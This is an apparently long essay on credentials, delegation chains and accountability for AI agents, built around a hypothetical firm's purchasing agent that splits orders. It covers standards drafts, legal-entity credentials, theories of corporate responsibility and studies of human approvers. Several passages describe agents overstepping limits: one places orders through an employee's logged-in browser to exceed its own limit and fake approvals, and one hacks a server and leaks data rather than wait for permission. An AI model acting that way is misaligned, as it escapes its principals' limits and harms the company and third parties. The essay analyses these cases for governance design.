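The actor field comes from RFC 8693, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, January 2020), a standard published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical rules. The standard describes how a program can exchange one token for another, and it distinguishes delegation from impersonation. Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity and the new token shows it acting for the user. Under impersonation, the token names only the user, so the receiving system can't tell the program from the user. A secretary who signs a letter "for Ms Berg" acts under delegation, while one who writes Ms Berg's own signature impersonates her, even if she told him to.

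Whether the supplier can see that an agent is involved therefore depends on how Halden has set up its login service. To get a delegation token, the purchasing software submits both the buyer's token and the agent's own. If it submits only the buyer's, the standard does not allow delegation, and the new token names only the buyer. Even if it submits both, the login service decides whether the new token names both the buyer and the agent.

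When one agent passes work to another, the token can list all the actors so far, nested with the current actor outermost. Jones and colleagues include the earlier actors for information only, and forbid the receiving system to use them when it decides whether to allow a request. If Halden listed its head of procurement among the earlier actors, an investigator could find her there later, but the supplier's software would have to ignore her when deciding whether to accept the order.

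The nested list also leaves out what each party granted. Each entry identifies an actor but has no spending limit or expiry date of its own. The may_act field is closer to a grant because it specifies in advance who may act for the subject. The buyer's token could use it to name the purchasing agent, but this field also only identifies a party. Halden would have to put a limit in the scope field or somewhere else, and the supplier's system would have to be able to interpret it.

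Withdrawing authority is another weak point. Under the standard, an exchange is a single event that does not closely link the new token to the old one. Suppose Halden dismisses the buyer at noon and cancels the buyer's token. A token that the agent obtained at 11:59 still works until it expires, unless Halden's systems cancel it too. The standard's examples include a one-minute token and a one-hour token, and a purchasing agent can place many orders in an hour.

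### Who stands at the start in the IETF's drafts

RFC 8693 does not require the subject to be a person, although its examples mostly use an ordinary user. In 2026 several engineers wrote Internet-Drafts about who should stand at the start of an agent's chain. Internet-Drafts are working papers that anyone may submit to the IETF. They are not standards, and they lapse after six months unless someone renews them.

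Several proposals put a human at the start of the chain. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the root as the original authorisation "granted by a human principal". *Agent Identity Architecture* (2026) is meant to show how an agent's actions relate to "a responsible human". *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) starts from agents that act for human users across organisational boundaries. Outside the IETF, *Who is the 'I' in AI?* holds that an identity scheme is adequate only if a responsible human principal is accountable for an agent's independent actions.

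The preference for starting the chain with a person comes from the usual OAuth procedure, in which a person logs in through a browser, reads what the program wants and approves it. A company can't log in, so an employee does, and the token names that employee as the user. Another reasonable argument for starting with a person is that an investigator can question them. But the employee may have had no power to commit the company, and the company is the principal in law whoever gave the approval. Some agents, such as one that reorders lubricant every Monday, also run with nobody there to approve the request.

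*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) comes closer to how companies work because it defines the user as "the human or organisation on whose behalf an Agent acts". It says that a user who is a natural person is the subject of any token issued for the task and the original authorising party in any delegation chain. It gives no matching rule for organisations, so an engineer at Halden could not tell whether the company should appear as the subject, as the issuer or not at all.

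The draft's sample token does not settle the matter. Its subject is the agent, and a separate list puts the user before the agent. If that user is a person, the sample departs from the draft's own rule. The draft describes the field names as placeholders, so this looks unfinished rather than deliberate. This is the draft's second version, dated 7 September 2026. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, had asked for an IETF session on the subject, but the IETF declined in July.

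Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, defines the principal as the human "or other ultimately-accountable entity" on whose behalf an agent acts. A company could be such an entity, although the draft then refers mostly to a human principal. Reece uses a separate term, the originating organisation, for the organisation that uses its keys to vouch for the identity or authority at the root of the chain. If Halden rents its purchasing agent from a software firm whose servers issue the tokens, the software firm is the originating organisation and Halden is the principal. A supplier that mistook the software firm for its customer would bill the wrong company.

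In *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), agents obtain tokens to act for both users and organisations. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* that agents act for a user, for a system or "on their own behalf". By September 2026 an IETF working group had adopted their draft and replaced it with a successor. This brings the work a step closer to a standard, though the wording may still change.

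In the draft, "on their own behalf" means only that the agent gets a token for itself and that no user has delegated anything to it. A lawyer could easily misread the phrase as making the agent its own principal.

### The buyer as subject, the agent as actor

One of Halden's ten orders, for €4,900, is enough to compare the possibilities. Suppose that Halden's login service issues the agent's token, and that the supplier obtained the service's public key when it opened Halden's account. If a buyer starts the agent, a delegation token could look like this:

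```
iss:    Halden login service
sub:    buyer 17
act:    purchasing agent 3
aud:    supplier's ordering system
scope:  place-orders
exp:    10:05
```

The supplier can verify that Halden's login service issued the token for this ordering system, that the token has not expired, and that an agent is acting for buyer 17. The supplier can also tell the order apart from one the buyer typed in personally, which it could not do with an impersonation token.

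The token leaves out most of what Halden's directors would ask about. It does not show that buyer 17 may approve only up to €5,000, that the head of procurement gave the agent its job, or that nine similar orders meet the same need. It also puts the buyer where the principal would normally appear. Halden appears only through a server name, which the supplier knows is Halden's because of what the two companies arranged when they opened the account.

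Even the agent's identity can be unclear. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile*, notes that an agent platform commonly registers as a single program and then runs many agents under that name, so they all present the same identity to the systems they contact. He proposes giving each running agent an identifier that an attester, usually the platform, vouches for. A company could also vouch for the agents it runs on someone else's platform. For Halden, that would help to show that the agent was its own and not another customer's.

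### The agent as its own subject

When the order comes from a schedule, no buyer asks for anything. The agent can then obtain a token in its own name:

```
iss:        Halden login service
sub:        purchasing agent 3
client_id:  purchasing agent 3
aud:        supplier's ordering system
scope:      place-orders
exp:        10:05
```

The supplier can verify that Halden's login service recognises this agent and lets it place orders. It learns nothing about any person, and can't tell whether anyone at Halden still knows the agent exists. For a scheduled order, this record is still more accurate than one naming an employee who did nothing that day, such as the engineer who set up the lubricant orders and has since resigned.

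Using the agent's own token would be misleading if a buyer had started the agent, because the supplier would see only an agent with a general permission to place orders, without the buyer's identity or €5,000 limit. Halden should therefore not use this token for every order merely because it is easier to set up.

Neither token proves by itself that Halden is the customer, but this may not matter for two companies that trade regularly. Their contract can provide that Halden accepts responsibility for every order that arrives with a valid token from its login service. It is harder for a supplier that has never dealt with Halden, or one that wants to know whether a large order had proper approval.

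### A chain from the company to the agent

The third kind of record contains the grants themselves. No common standard produces it in this form, but the content could be:

```
GRANT 1
from:    Halden Pumps (legal entity)
to:      head of procurement
may:     approve purchases up to €50,000
signed:  Halden Pumps

GRANT 2
from:    head of procurement
to:      purchasing agent 3
may:     order machine parts, up to €5,000 per order,
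         without splitting purchases
signed:  head of procurement

ORDER
by:      purchasing agent 3
for:     parts, €4,900
signed:  purchasing agent 3
```

A company cannot sign anything itself, so Halden's signature means that the people who control its key have used it. The supplier can check all three signatures and see that the second grant is narrower than the first, as attenuation requires, and that this order is within the agent's limit. Halden, a legal person, is at the root of the chain, and an identifiable role connects it to the software.

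Because the chain includes the ban on splitting, it could also serve as the notice of limits that Halden would otherwise have to send its suppliers separately. Suppliers would have better evidence against a company that later denied giving its agent any authority.

The chain omits the buyer, however. The agent was acting under the buyer's authority on the day of the ten orders, so a complete chain would need another entry for the buyer and the buyer's limit. The chain also omits the board resolution behind the first grant and any proof that the head of procurement was allowed to pass her power to an agent. It doesn't mention the outside sourcing firm's agent, which chose the supplier. That agent influenced the purchase without receiving or passing on any authority to make it.

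Liu and colleagues' design is close to the lower half of this chain. They note that the ordinary actor field records who acted but not the limits at each step, and that the issuing server fills it in without proof from the agents concerned. In their draft, each handover between agents has its own record, which the server must sign. They recommend that the agent handing over the work also sign it, so that the server cannot invent a handover and the agent cannot later deny one. Each step's scope must be the same as or narrower than that of the step before.

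The draft's format begins too late for a company, because the parties in each record are agents with software identifiers. Halden's grant to its head of procurement, and her grant to the first agent, happen before that. The draft includes only a reference to the original authorisation, such as the number of a consent record or a log entry. Halden could point this reference at the head of procurement's written mandate, and someone resolving a dispute could then ask for the document. A supplier deciding within a second whether to accept an order would see only a reference number.

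Companies also have reasons not to show suppliers the whole chain. A supplier that knows Halden's buyers can approve up to €5,000 may start quoting prices just under that limit. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that the information an agent passes to other organisations can reveal how large a task is and who took part earlier. Jones and colleagues advise putting only the necessary data in a token, and allow the user to be pseudonymous. A sensible compromise would give the supplier the company, the role and the limits that it must respect, and leave out the employee's name unless there is a dispute.

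### From a key to a real company

The chain works only if the key that signed for "Halden Pumps" really belongs to Halden, since anyone can create a key and give it that name. Reece separates obtaining another organisation's key, which technology can handle, from knowing that the key represents the real organisation. Knowing this always depends on some initial act that ties the key to the organisation. Once someone has done this properly, later keys can build on it, so the companies need not repeat the check for every order.

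The verifiable LEI is an attempt to do the initial check once, for everybody. An LEI, or legal entity identifier, is a 20-character code for a company or other organisation. Regulators introduced the system after the 2008 financial crisis, when they had trouble working out which companies owed money to which. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a non-profit that the Financial Stability Board set up in 2014, runs it, and approved issuers check each applicant's details against sources such as business registers. The code is public, so quoting it proves nothing about who is quoting it. The verifiable version adds signed digital credentials, in four steps:

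1. GLEIF holds the keys at the top of the system. It accredits certain firms as issuers and gives each one a credential that it has signed.
2. A company with a current LEI applies to an accredited issuer. The issuer checks the LEI and the identity of the company's representatives, and then issues a credential for the company.
3. The company decides who may hold a credential for a role in it. For an official post, such as chief executive, the accredited issuer checks the person and issues the credential with the company's authorisation. For other roles, the company can issue the credential itself.
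4. The person signs a document with a key of her own. The recipient follows the signatures from her credential to the company's, from there to the issuer's and finally to GLEIF's, and checks that nobody has revoked any of them.

If Halden used this system, an overseas supplier could check that a grant came from Halden's head of procurement without having dealt with either before. The supplier would need to trust only GLEIF's key and the checks that GLEIF requires. This is close to Reece's call for one organisation to be able to verify another's authority without a prior agreement.

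The role credential contains the company's LEI, the person's name and the role, but not the person's spending limit. A head of procurement may have authority to spend €50,000 at one company and €5 million at another, so the supplier needs a further signed document that states the limit. The system also works only for organisations that have an LEI. A few million have one, largely because of financial regulation, but many small manufacturers and their suppliers have never needed one.

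### GLEIF's proposal for agents

GLEIF's working paper *Agentic AI in Payments* (September 2026) proposes extending the system to agents. Its main idea is an Agent Mandate Credential, which an agent would present to prove its identity, the authority it has received and its connection to an organisation. For Halden, this credential could hold the second grant in the chain above, from the head of procurement to the purchasing agent. The paper includes a pilot concept for supplier payments and treasury automation, which is close to Halden's situation.

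According to the paper, existing law can already allocate responsibility for agents, but companies lack practical ways to prove what authority they delegated and to produce reliable evidence in a dispute. That fits Halden's case, which depends on proving facts about limits and approvals.

The hardest practical problem GLEIF raises is how quickly companies will create and retire agents. It expects agents to work in groups on many small tasks, sometimes for a short time, so the responsible company may have to issue and revoke credentials almost continuously. An outside firm would struggle to approve every new credential at that pace. It seems better to have outside firms check the company and its senior roles, and let the company issue credentials to its own agents. The supplier would then rely on Halden's word for the last part of the chain, much as it does when Halden sends a new employee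 to collect a delivery.

GLEIF runs the identifier system and would benefit if agents came to depend on it. The paper does not represent GLEIF's official position, and it presents the mandate credential as a design for discussion and testing. Payment firms are also building mandates. In 2025, Google announced a protocol in which a consumer's mandate either confirms a particular purchase or sets rules within which an agent may buy. These products already show merchants that a customer agreed to something. But because they are designed for consumers, who have no board or head of procurement, they do not show who inside a company had the power to give the mandate.

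### European Business Wallets

The European Union may provide an official alternative. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a regulation on European Business Wallets, digital tools that companies and public bodies could use to identify themselves, sign or seal documents and exchange verified documents across the EU. A company could let several people use its wallet and later withdraw their access. The wallet would be voluntary for companies, but public bodies would have to accept it.

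A Commission proposal binds nobody until the European Parliament and the Council adopt it. Public bodies would not have to accept the wallets until two years after it entered into force. Halden and its supplier therefore can't count on using the wallets for orders placed in December 2026. Even after the two years, private suppliers would not have to accept them, so the wallets would probably spread first among companies that deal with government offices.

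For agents, the most useful part would be official confirmation of who the company is and who may represent it. Halden could base its agents' mandates on that confirmation. GLEIF has also considered how its credentials could work with the wallets. But someone at Halden would still have to write each agent's limits and keep them up to date, whichever system supplied the company's identity.

### Valid credentials and improper grants

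A supplier that has checked every signature knows that the holders of certain keys made certain grants, but not whether Halden's rules allowed them to. Suppose the board reduces the head of procurement's limit to €20,000 in October, and nobody replaces her credential. In November she signs a grant that lets an agent spend €30,000. The signatures are valid and each grant is narrower than the one before, but she had no actual authority to make that grant.

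Other mistakes are just as hard to see from outside. An administrator might issue the role credential to someone who is only standing in for a colleague on holiday, or the board might never have let the head of procurement pass on her power to approve purchases. Software can compare two amounts in a chain, but to find these mistakes someone has to compare the chain with the company's resolutions and job descriptions.

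An improper grant may still bind Halden through apparent authority, since a current credential in Halden's name is a strong reason to believe that its holder has the role. It seems fair that Halden, rather than a supplier that knew nothing of the October decision, should bear the risk, since Halden could have revoked the credential. Inside the company, the board can use the same chain to find which grant exceeded the new limit and who signed it.

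The supplier also has to find out when a credential has been revoked. It can ask Halden about every order, which gives it a current answer but doesn't work if Halden's server is down. Halden also learns each time its agent uses its authority. The supplier can instead check a recent list of revoked credentials. Reece prefers to avoid a call for every action, but wants a limit on the age of the supplier's information so that the supplier can refuse an order when its list is out of date. A list from that morning might do for a €4,900 order of parts, but most suppliers would want a fresher one for a large payment.

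### An agent behind an employee's login

All these records depend on the agent using the credentials meant for it. If the buyer is logged in to the supplier's website and lets the agent work in the same browser, the agent can place an order through the buyer's account. The supplier's records then show an ordinary order from the buyer, with no mention of an agent or a grant. The agent has bypassed the chain, even if every part of the chain is valid.

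Reece distinguishes this from an agent misusing authority it received through the proper channel. If Halden's agent uses its own token to split a purchase, the record at least identifies the agent and may show the limits it was supposed to respect. If the agent uses the buyer's login, a valid grant may exist, but the agent did not place the order under it. Reece leaves a solution out of the scope of his draft.

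A borrowed login can also widen what the agent is able to do. Halden's rules limit the agent to €5,000 per order, but if the head of procurement leaves her account open on the machine where the agent runs, the supplier's website may accept a single order for €49,000. The agent would not have split the purchase, but it would still have gone beyond its job, and the website would record the order as her decision.

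Approvals also become unreliable when the agent works with the approver's own login. Some companies want a person to confirm each large payment when the agent tries to make it. Reece wants evidence of such a decision to relate to one particular action and to come from an accountable human other than the agent. With a shared login, no record can establish that a different party approved. Halden might find a confirmation from its head of procurement for the €49,000 order and be unable to tell whether she or the agent gave it.

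Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the language model access to an agent's credentials, which makes it harder for a malicious message to trick the model into revealing them. They also note that an agent using OAuth does not need the user's password. But an agent can also act without the password by controlling a browser where the user is already logged in, and many business systems do not use OAuth throughout. Sweeney (2026), an engineer commenting on Kühlewind and Birkholz's plans on an IETF mailing list, asked how a chain should continue when one link uses a browser cookie, a fixed access key or a home-made session token.

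The most reliable protection is for Halden to run the agent on a machine where no employee is logged in, store no employees' passwords there and give the agent access only through its own token. Reece adds that the receiving system could refuse ordinary logins from agents, but it would first have to recognise that an agent was making the request. A supplier could require companies to send all agent orders through a separate channel. That would work for companies that try to comply, but an order that an agent places through the buyer's browser would still look like the buyer's own.

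## Whether a named person must answer for the agent

Giving the agent its own credentials keeps the head of procurement's name off orders she did not place. But Halden's directors may still want a named person who must explain the ten orders and face consequences if the explanation is poor. Contract law doesn't identify that person, because Halden can owe the supplier the money whoever was at fault. Many people nevertheless think every delegation chain should end in a named human, and several of the technical drafts on agents assume this.

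### The argument for a named human

The argument rests on three premises.

1. An organisation acts only through people, so there are people behind everything its AI agent does.
2. Penalties on people change conduct, whereas software has nothing to fear from a penalty.
3. People neglect a responsibility that belongs to nobody in particular.

If all three are true, it seems to follow that each agent needs a named person who answers for what it does.

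Different people gave Halden's purchasing agent its job, set its limits and started it. The fact that people are behind the agent gives no reason to choose one of them to answer for it. Nor does it show that any of them did wrong, since a series of reasonable choices can still lead an agent to a bad result.

The premise about penalties is partly right, since software has no job or reputation to lose. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) partly accepts the reply that regulating the firm is enough, as it is for autopilots and medical devices. But a firm's liability mostly takes effect after the harm, so he wants firms to turn it into controls that work beforehand, such as narrow permissions, independent approval and a way to undo mistakes.

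Fear of a penalty improves only what the penalised person controls. If Halden's operations manager can't change the agent's settings, the threat of dismissal won't make the agent safer. It may only lead the manager to collect signatures from colleagues or refuse the job. A penalty on the company can also change conduct, because directors who want to avoid a second fine can pay for a better check.

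There is good evidence that people neglect shared responsibilities. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of those who thought nobody else could hear went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could. An alert sent to a shared mailbox can go unopened for the same reason.

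But naming someone doesn't guarantee that they pay attention to the agent. Microsoft's service can make a manager the sponsor of an agent she has never heard of. Naming one person may also lead others to look less carefully. An accounts clerk who notices ten similar invoices may assume that the agent's owner has already dealt with them.

I would put most weight on neglect.

Neglect is the most convincing of the three grounds, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the argument's. It is a reason to assign someone in advance to look after the agent, but not to blame that person for everything the agent later does.

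### Many hands

In a 1980 article on public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it. He called this the problem of many hands.

Thompson preferred to ask what each official contributed to a decision, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it. Ignorance is a poor excuse for an official who ought to have known better. He rejected the easy answers of blaming whoever is at the top, even if that person had no real part in the decision, and blaming the whole group, which treats a clerk who objected the same as a minister who insisted.

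At Halden, the head of procurement did not know how the agent would carry out a large request, the engineer who opened its account did not know the purchasing rules, and the buyer did not know the agent's settings, so each has a partial excuse. If a human clerk had chosen to split the purchase, Halden could at least question the clerk. Because software split it, no person made that choice, and the shares of blame may add up to less than the harm seems to deserve.

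Thompson's approach favours naming several people, each for a particular contribution, over naming one person for the whole result. In later work he argued that the people who design an organisation can be responsible for foreseeable failures in how it divides up work. This later view suits AI agents well, because people usually make the important decisions before the agent starts.

### The moral crumple zone

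In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light in the control room had gone out, which the operators took to mean that the valve was shut, but it meant only that the system had sent the signal to shut it. The operators then cut back the emergency cooling water, and early accounts stressed their mistakes. They were formally in control, but the panel did not show them the plant's true condition.

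A rule that requires a named human can create the same situation if the organisation is free to choose the name. Suppose Halden makes a junior buyer the approver of every agent order. The buyer sees one order at a time, each for €4,900 and within the limit. When the total comes to light, Halden's record shows ten approvals by the buyer but doesn't name the people who decided what the approval screen would show.

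Elish's argument gives a reason to match each person's responsibility to what they could see and change, and to be suspicious when the person named in the record is whoever was nearest. It doesn't excuse every operator, since an approver who ignores a clear warning has done something wrong.

### Organisations as responsible agents

Some philosophers deny that responsibility has to end with a human. In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), Peter French argued that a company makes decisions through its organisational chart and its rules for which decisions count as the company's. When employees follow these, the company acts for its own reasons, which may differ from any employee's. He concluded that a company can be morally responsible in its own right.

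Christian List and Philip Pettit developed this view in *Group Agency* (2011). They showed that a group can reach a judgement that most of its members reject. Suppose Halden's board has three directors who agree that the agent should buy parts unsupervised only if it is reliable and the savings are large.

| | Is the agent reliable? | Are the savings large? | Should it buy unsupervised? |
|---|---|---|---|
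| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the two grounds and follows the result, Halden lets the agent buy unsupervised, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. Blaming director A alone would be odd, since the company's procedure decided the matter, not A's vote. But the directors chose that procedure and knew how it worked, so they can still be responsible for keeping it.

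List and Pettit hold that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options and controls which one it takes. Its members can also be responsible for their own part. Holding the group responsible matters most when every member has an excuse. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the manslaughter case against the company collapsed because prosecutors could not show that any one senior person was guilty.

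In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List compared companies with AI systems, since both are non-human and pursue goals. He tentatively accepted that an AI system might one day qualify as a responsible agent. For high-stakes uses, he thought regulators should allow autonomous systems only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or if a person or company has taken over the liability. His condition therefore doesn't require a named human.

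This view is the philosophical counterpart of Petrin's proposal to place duties directly on the organisation. It gives a good account of who deserves blame when everyone's part was small. It is less helpful for prevention, because a company can open an alert or switch off an agent only through its people or software they set up. Even if Halden accepted full responsibility for its agent, it would still need to decide who reads the weekly spending report.

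### The UK Senior Managers regime

British financial regulation holds both the organisation and named individuals responsible. Under the Senior Managers regime, which began with banks in 2016 and reached most other financial firms in 2019, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026), a lawyers' note on a review of AI in retail finance, describes the regime as a possible safeguard against firms that pursue growth through AI without enough oversight.

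The regime doesn't make managers liable for everything that goes wrong. Under section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has to show three things:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- the manager was responsible at the time for the part of the business where this happened;
- the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

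An earlier version of the law would have made managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps. Parliament removed that requirement in 2016.

A failure at the British bank TSB shows how a named person can be held accountable for technology. In 2018 the bank moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them then had trouble using their accounts for weeks. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, also fined the former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had not written the software or caused the faults himself, but the regulator found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised its outsourcing properly.

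That reasoning could extend to AI agents, but nobody yet knows how far. On 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good practice without making new rules. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, they include senior managers taking reasonable steps to understand AI risks in their areas and seeking expertise when they need it. The FCA also wants human oversight to be more than a box-ticking exercise. Some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who would govern them, and had no clear route for raising concerns when risks appeared.

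Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the FCA will expect a firm to be able to explain who oversees its AI models from day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying them. These can be different people, and usually should be, because a director can decide whether the firm uses agents but is unlikely to notice an odd pattern in the agents' daily activity.

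Lawyers do not think this settles the matter. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle says the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects. CMS's *The Mills Review* calls the application of "reasonable steps" to more autonomous AI an open question. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), the FCA plans to work with industry, other regulators and AI developers on a framework for agents in finance that will cover delegated authority and accountability.

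A manager whose agents take thousands of actions a day can reasonably be expected to know what the agents are able to do, insist on limits that software enforces, ask how often the checks catch planted mistakes, and make sure that someone can stop an agent at night, but not to read every action. Each of these duties leaves evidence that a regulator could examine. Halden makes pumps, so the regime doesn't apply to it, but the test would suit its internal rules well.

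### The EU and Singapore

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to natural persons who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that these people can understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to over-trust it, override its output and stop it.

The Act therefore requires human overseers, but it doesn't make them personally liable for the system's mistakes. The deployer must appoint them and can be fined for not doing so. An employer that gave the task to an untrained assistant with no power to stop the system would be in breach. This helps prevent a moral crumple zone. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, which would normally exclude Halden's purchasing agent, and because of the postponement it doesn't apply yet.

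Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to divide responsibilities among decision-makers, product teams, security staff and users, and to define when an agent needs a person's approval, such as before an irreversible action. It also recommends training the people who give approval and checking regularly that their oversight still works. For tracking, it suggests linking an agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. Because that link can be to a department instead of a named person, the framework leaves more room than the British regime for a unit to hold responsibility.

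Approval points help only if the agent has to wait. *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, a Business Times article by GovTech Singapore's chief technology officer, retells an example from the authority's May 2026 discussion paper. A woman tells her assistant agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. The server holding her data is down, so the agent hacks into it and leaks other people's information. Its reasoning shows that it would normally have asked her first, but it assumed she was asleep and thought the class might fill up.

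Nobody could fairly name the sleeping woman as the person who should have stopped the agent. Whoever let it treat silence as permission had a better chance to prevent the harm.

### Do human approvers catch agents' mistakes?

All three sets of rules assume that a competent person, given a real opportunity, will notice when something is wrong. Several studies from 2026 tested this, and people missed a large share of the errors.

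*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies actions that look harmless alone but break a rule when combined with earlier steps, which is close to Halden's problem. The study split 80 unpaid volunteers into four groups of 20 and gave each group a different approval screen. Each person decided on six harmful and six harmless requests.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
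|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information helped, but even with the best screen people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. The difference between the last two screens is uncertain, because the adjusted estimate ranged from about 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to about 4 more. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance. They also tested software that blocks suspicious actions before they happen, which cut the share of harmful effects that went through from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent.

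Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran a preregistered study in which 113 Americans who did not work in software supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of those actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 96 of 238 requests for these overreaching actions, or 40.3%, and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

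Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which few would regard as an error. The approval rate falls to about 32% if that action is excluded. But a third of participants also let the agent read private messages unrelated to the task.

Another group in Yan's study set standing rules in advance. Most chose "ask me" for most kinds of action, and they then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about. Participants in every group reported a lot of control, so an approver's sense of control is a poor guide to whether the check works.

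Skill helps people catch an agent's mistakes, but skilled people still miss some. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. When a mistake passed the automatic checks, participants found and fixed it in only 28 of 71 cases. Advanced programmers succeeded 57% of the time and beginners 17%, although the study had only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the mistake, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

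People who caught a hidden mistake spent almost 11 minutes on the task, compared with about 6 for those who missed it. A recent visible mistake seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. They caught half of the hidden mistakes that came straight after a visible one, and 1 in 11 when a correct task came in between, though those groups were small.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent's steps easier to check. In their final test, 12 people found errors faster with a new display but were not noticeably more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The researchers warn that listing an agent's steps can create an "illusion of accountability".

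### Approval under load

These experiments lasted from a few minutes to an hour or two, and an employee who approves requests all year may behave differently. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on a real workload. The study followed 802 developers at a software company whose management wanted to double output with AI. The number of proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

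The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Most of the extra reviewing was approvals without comment. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84% of changes.

The reduction in human review didn't produce an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly. That measure can miss defects that take a long time to appear, but the result is still a reason not to assume that less human review must mean more harm. The automated reviewers may have caught problems in the changes people no longer reviewed, or much of the earlier human review may have added little.

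Open-source projects show a similar but weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* covered 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors differently, so it may have more to do with who submits the changes than with AI.

 

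Human review also declined overall in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) as signs of automation increased.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they gave up reviewing permission requests because of time pressure, tiredness or too much information. One described refusing several requests, then seeing the agent try another way and being unable to tell whether it still stayed within the limit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files. User review played a part in 105 of them, including 80 where users had let the agent act without asking. Because the sample includes only reported problems, it can't show how often approval works.

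People catch some things that agents miss. In the three X-ray experiments described in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a human worked with a lead agent and several subordinate agents, and detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the subordinate agents' errors. Agents often found problems through code and logs, while the human was useful for judging whether results made physical sense. The human also made mistakes, and once said that no data had been collected when the files were already on disk.

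*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or uses artificial tasks, and none of these studies followed purchasing staff who approve an agent's orders. Still, the results agree well enough to show that an approval click is weak evidence that someone examined the action. A person who approved a request that hid the problem shouldn't have to answer for the result as if they had chosen it.

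### What governance specialists want

*Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones) draws on interviews with ten specialists at companies that were expanding their use of agents, and on a survey of 370 executives. Besides clear owners, nearly all the specialists wanted a company to start with an inventory showing who owns each agent, where it runs and whether it is active. One insisted on human validation before an agent changes settings on machinery. Another asked where in a chain of agents the "kill switch" was.

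In the survey, 80.2% of executives rated automatic blocks on agents that break policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of audit trails. For human oversight of high-impact decisions, 40% gave the top rating. That figure leaves out those who chose "critical", so the results don't show whether executives prefer automatic blocks to human judgement. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Their interviews record what specialists want rather than what has worked.

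Their wishes fit the experimental results fairly well. An owner needs an inventory, a record of what happened and a way to stop the agent, because without them the role is largely nominal.

### Who could fairly answer at Halden

Halden's ten orders can serve as a test. The table is based on the roles the company has already assigned and on the assumption that each person had the ordinary powers of their post.

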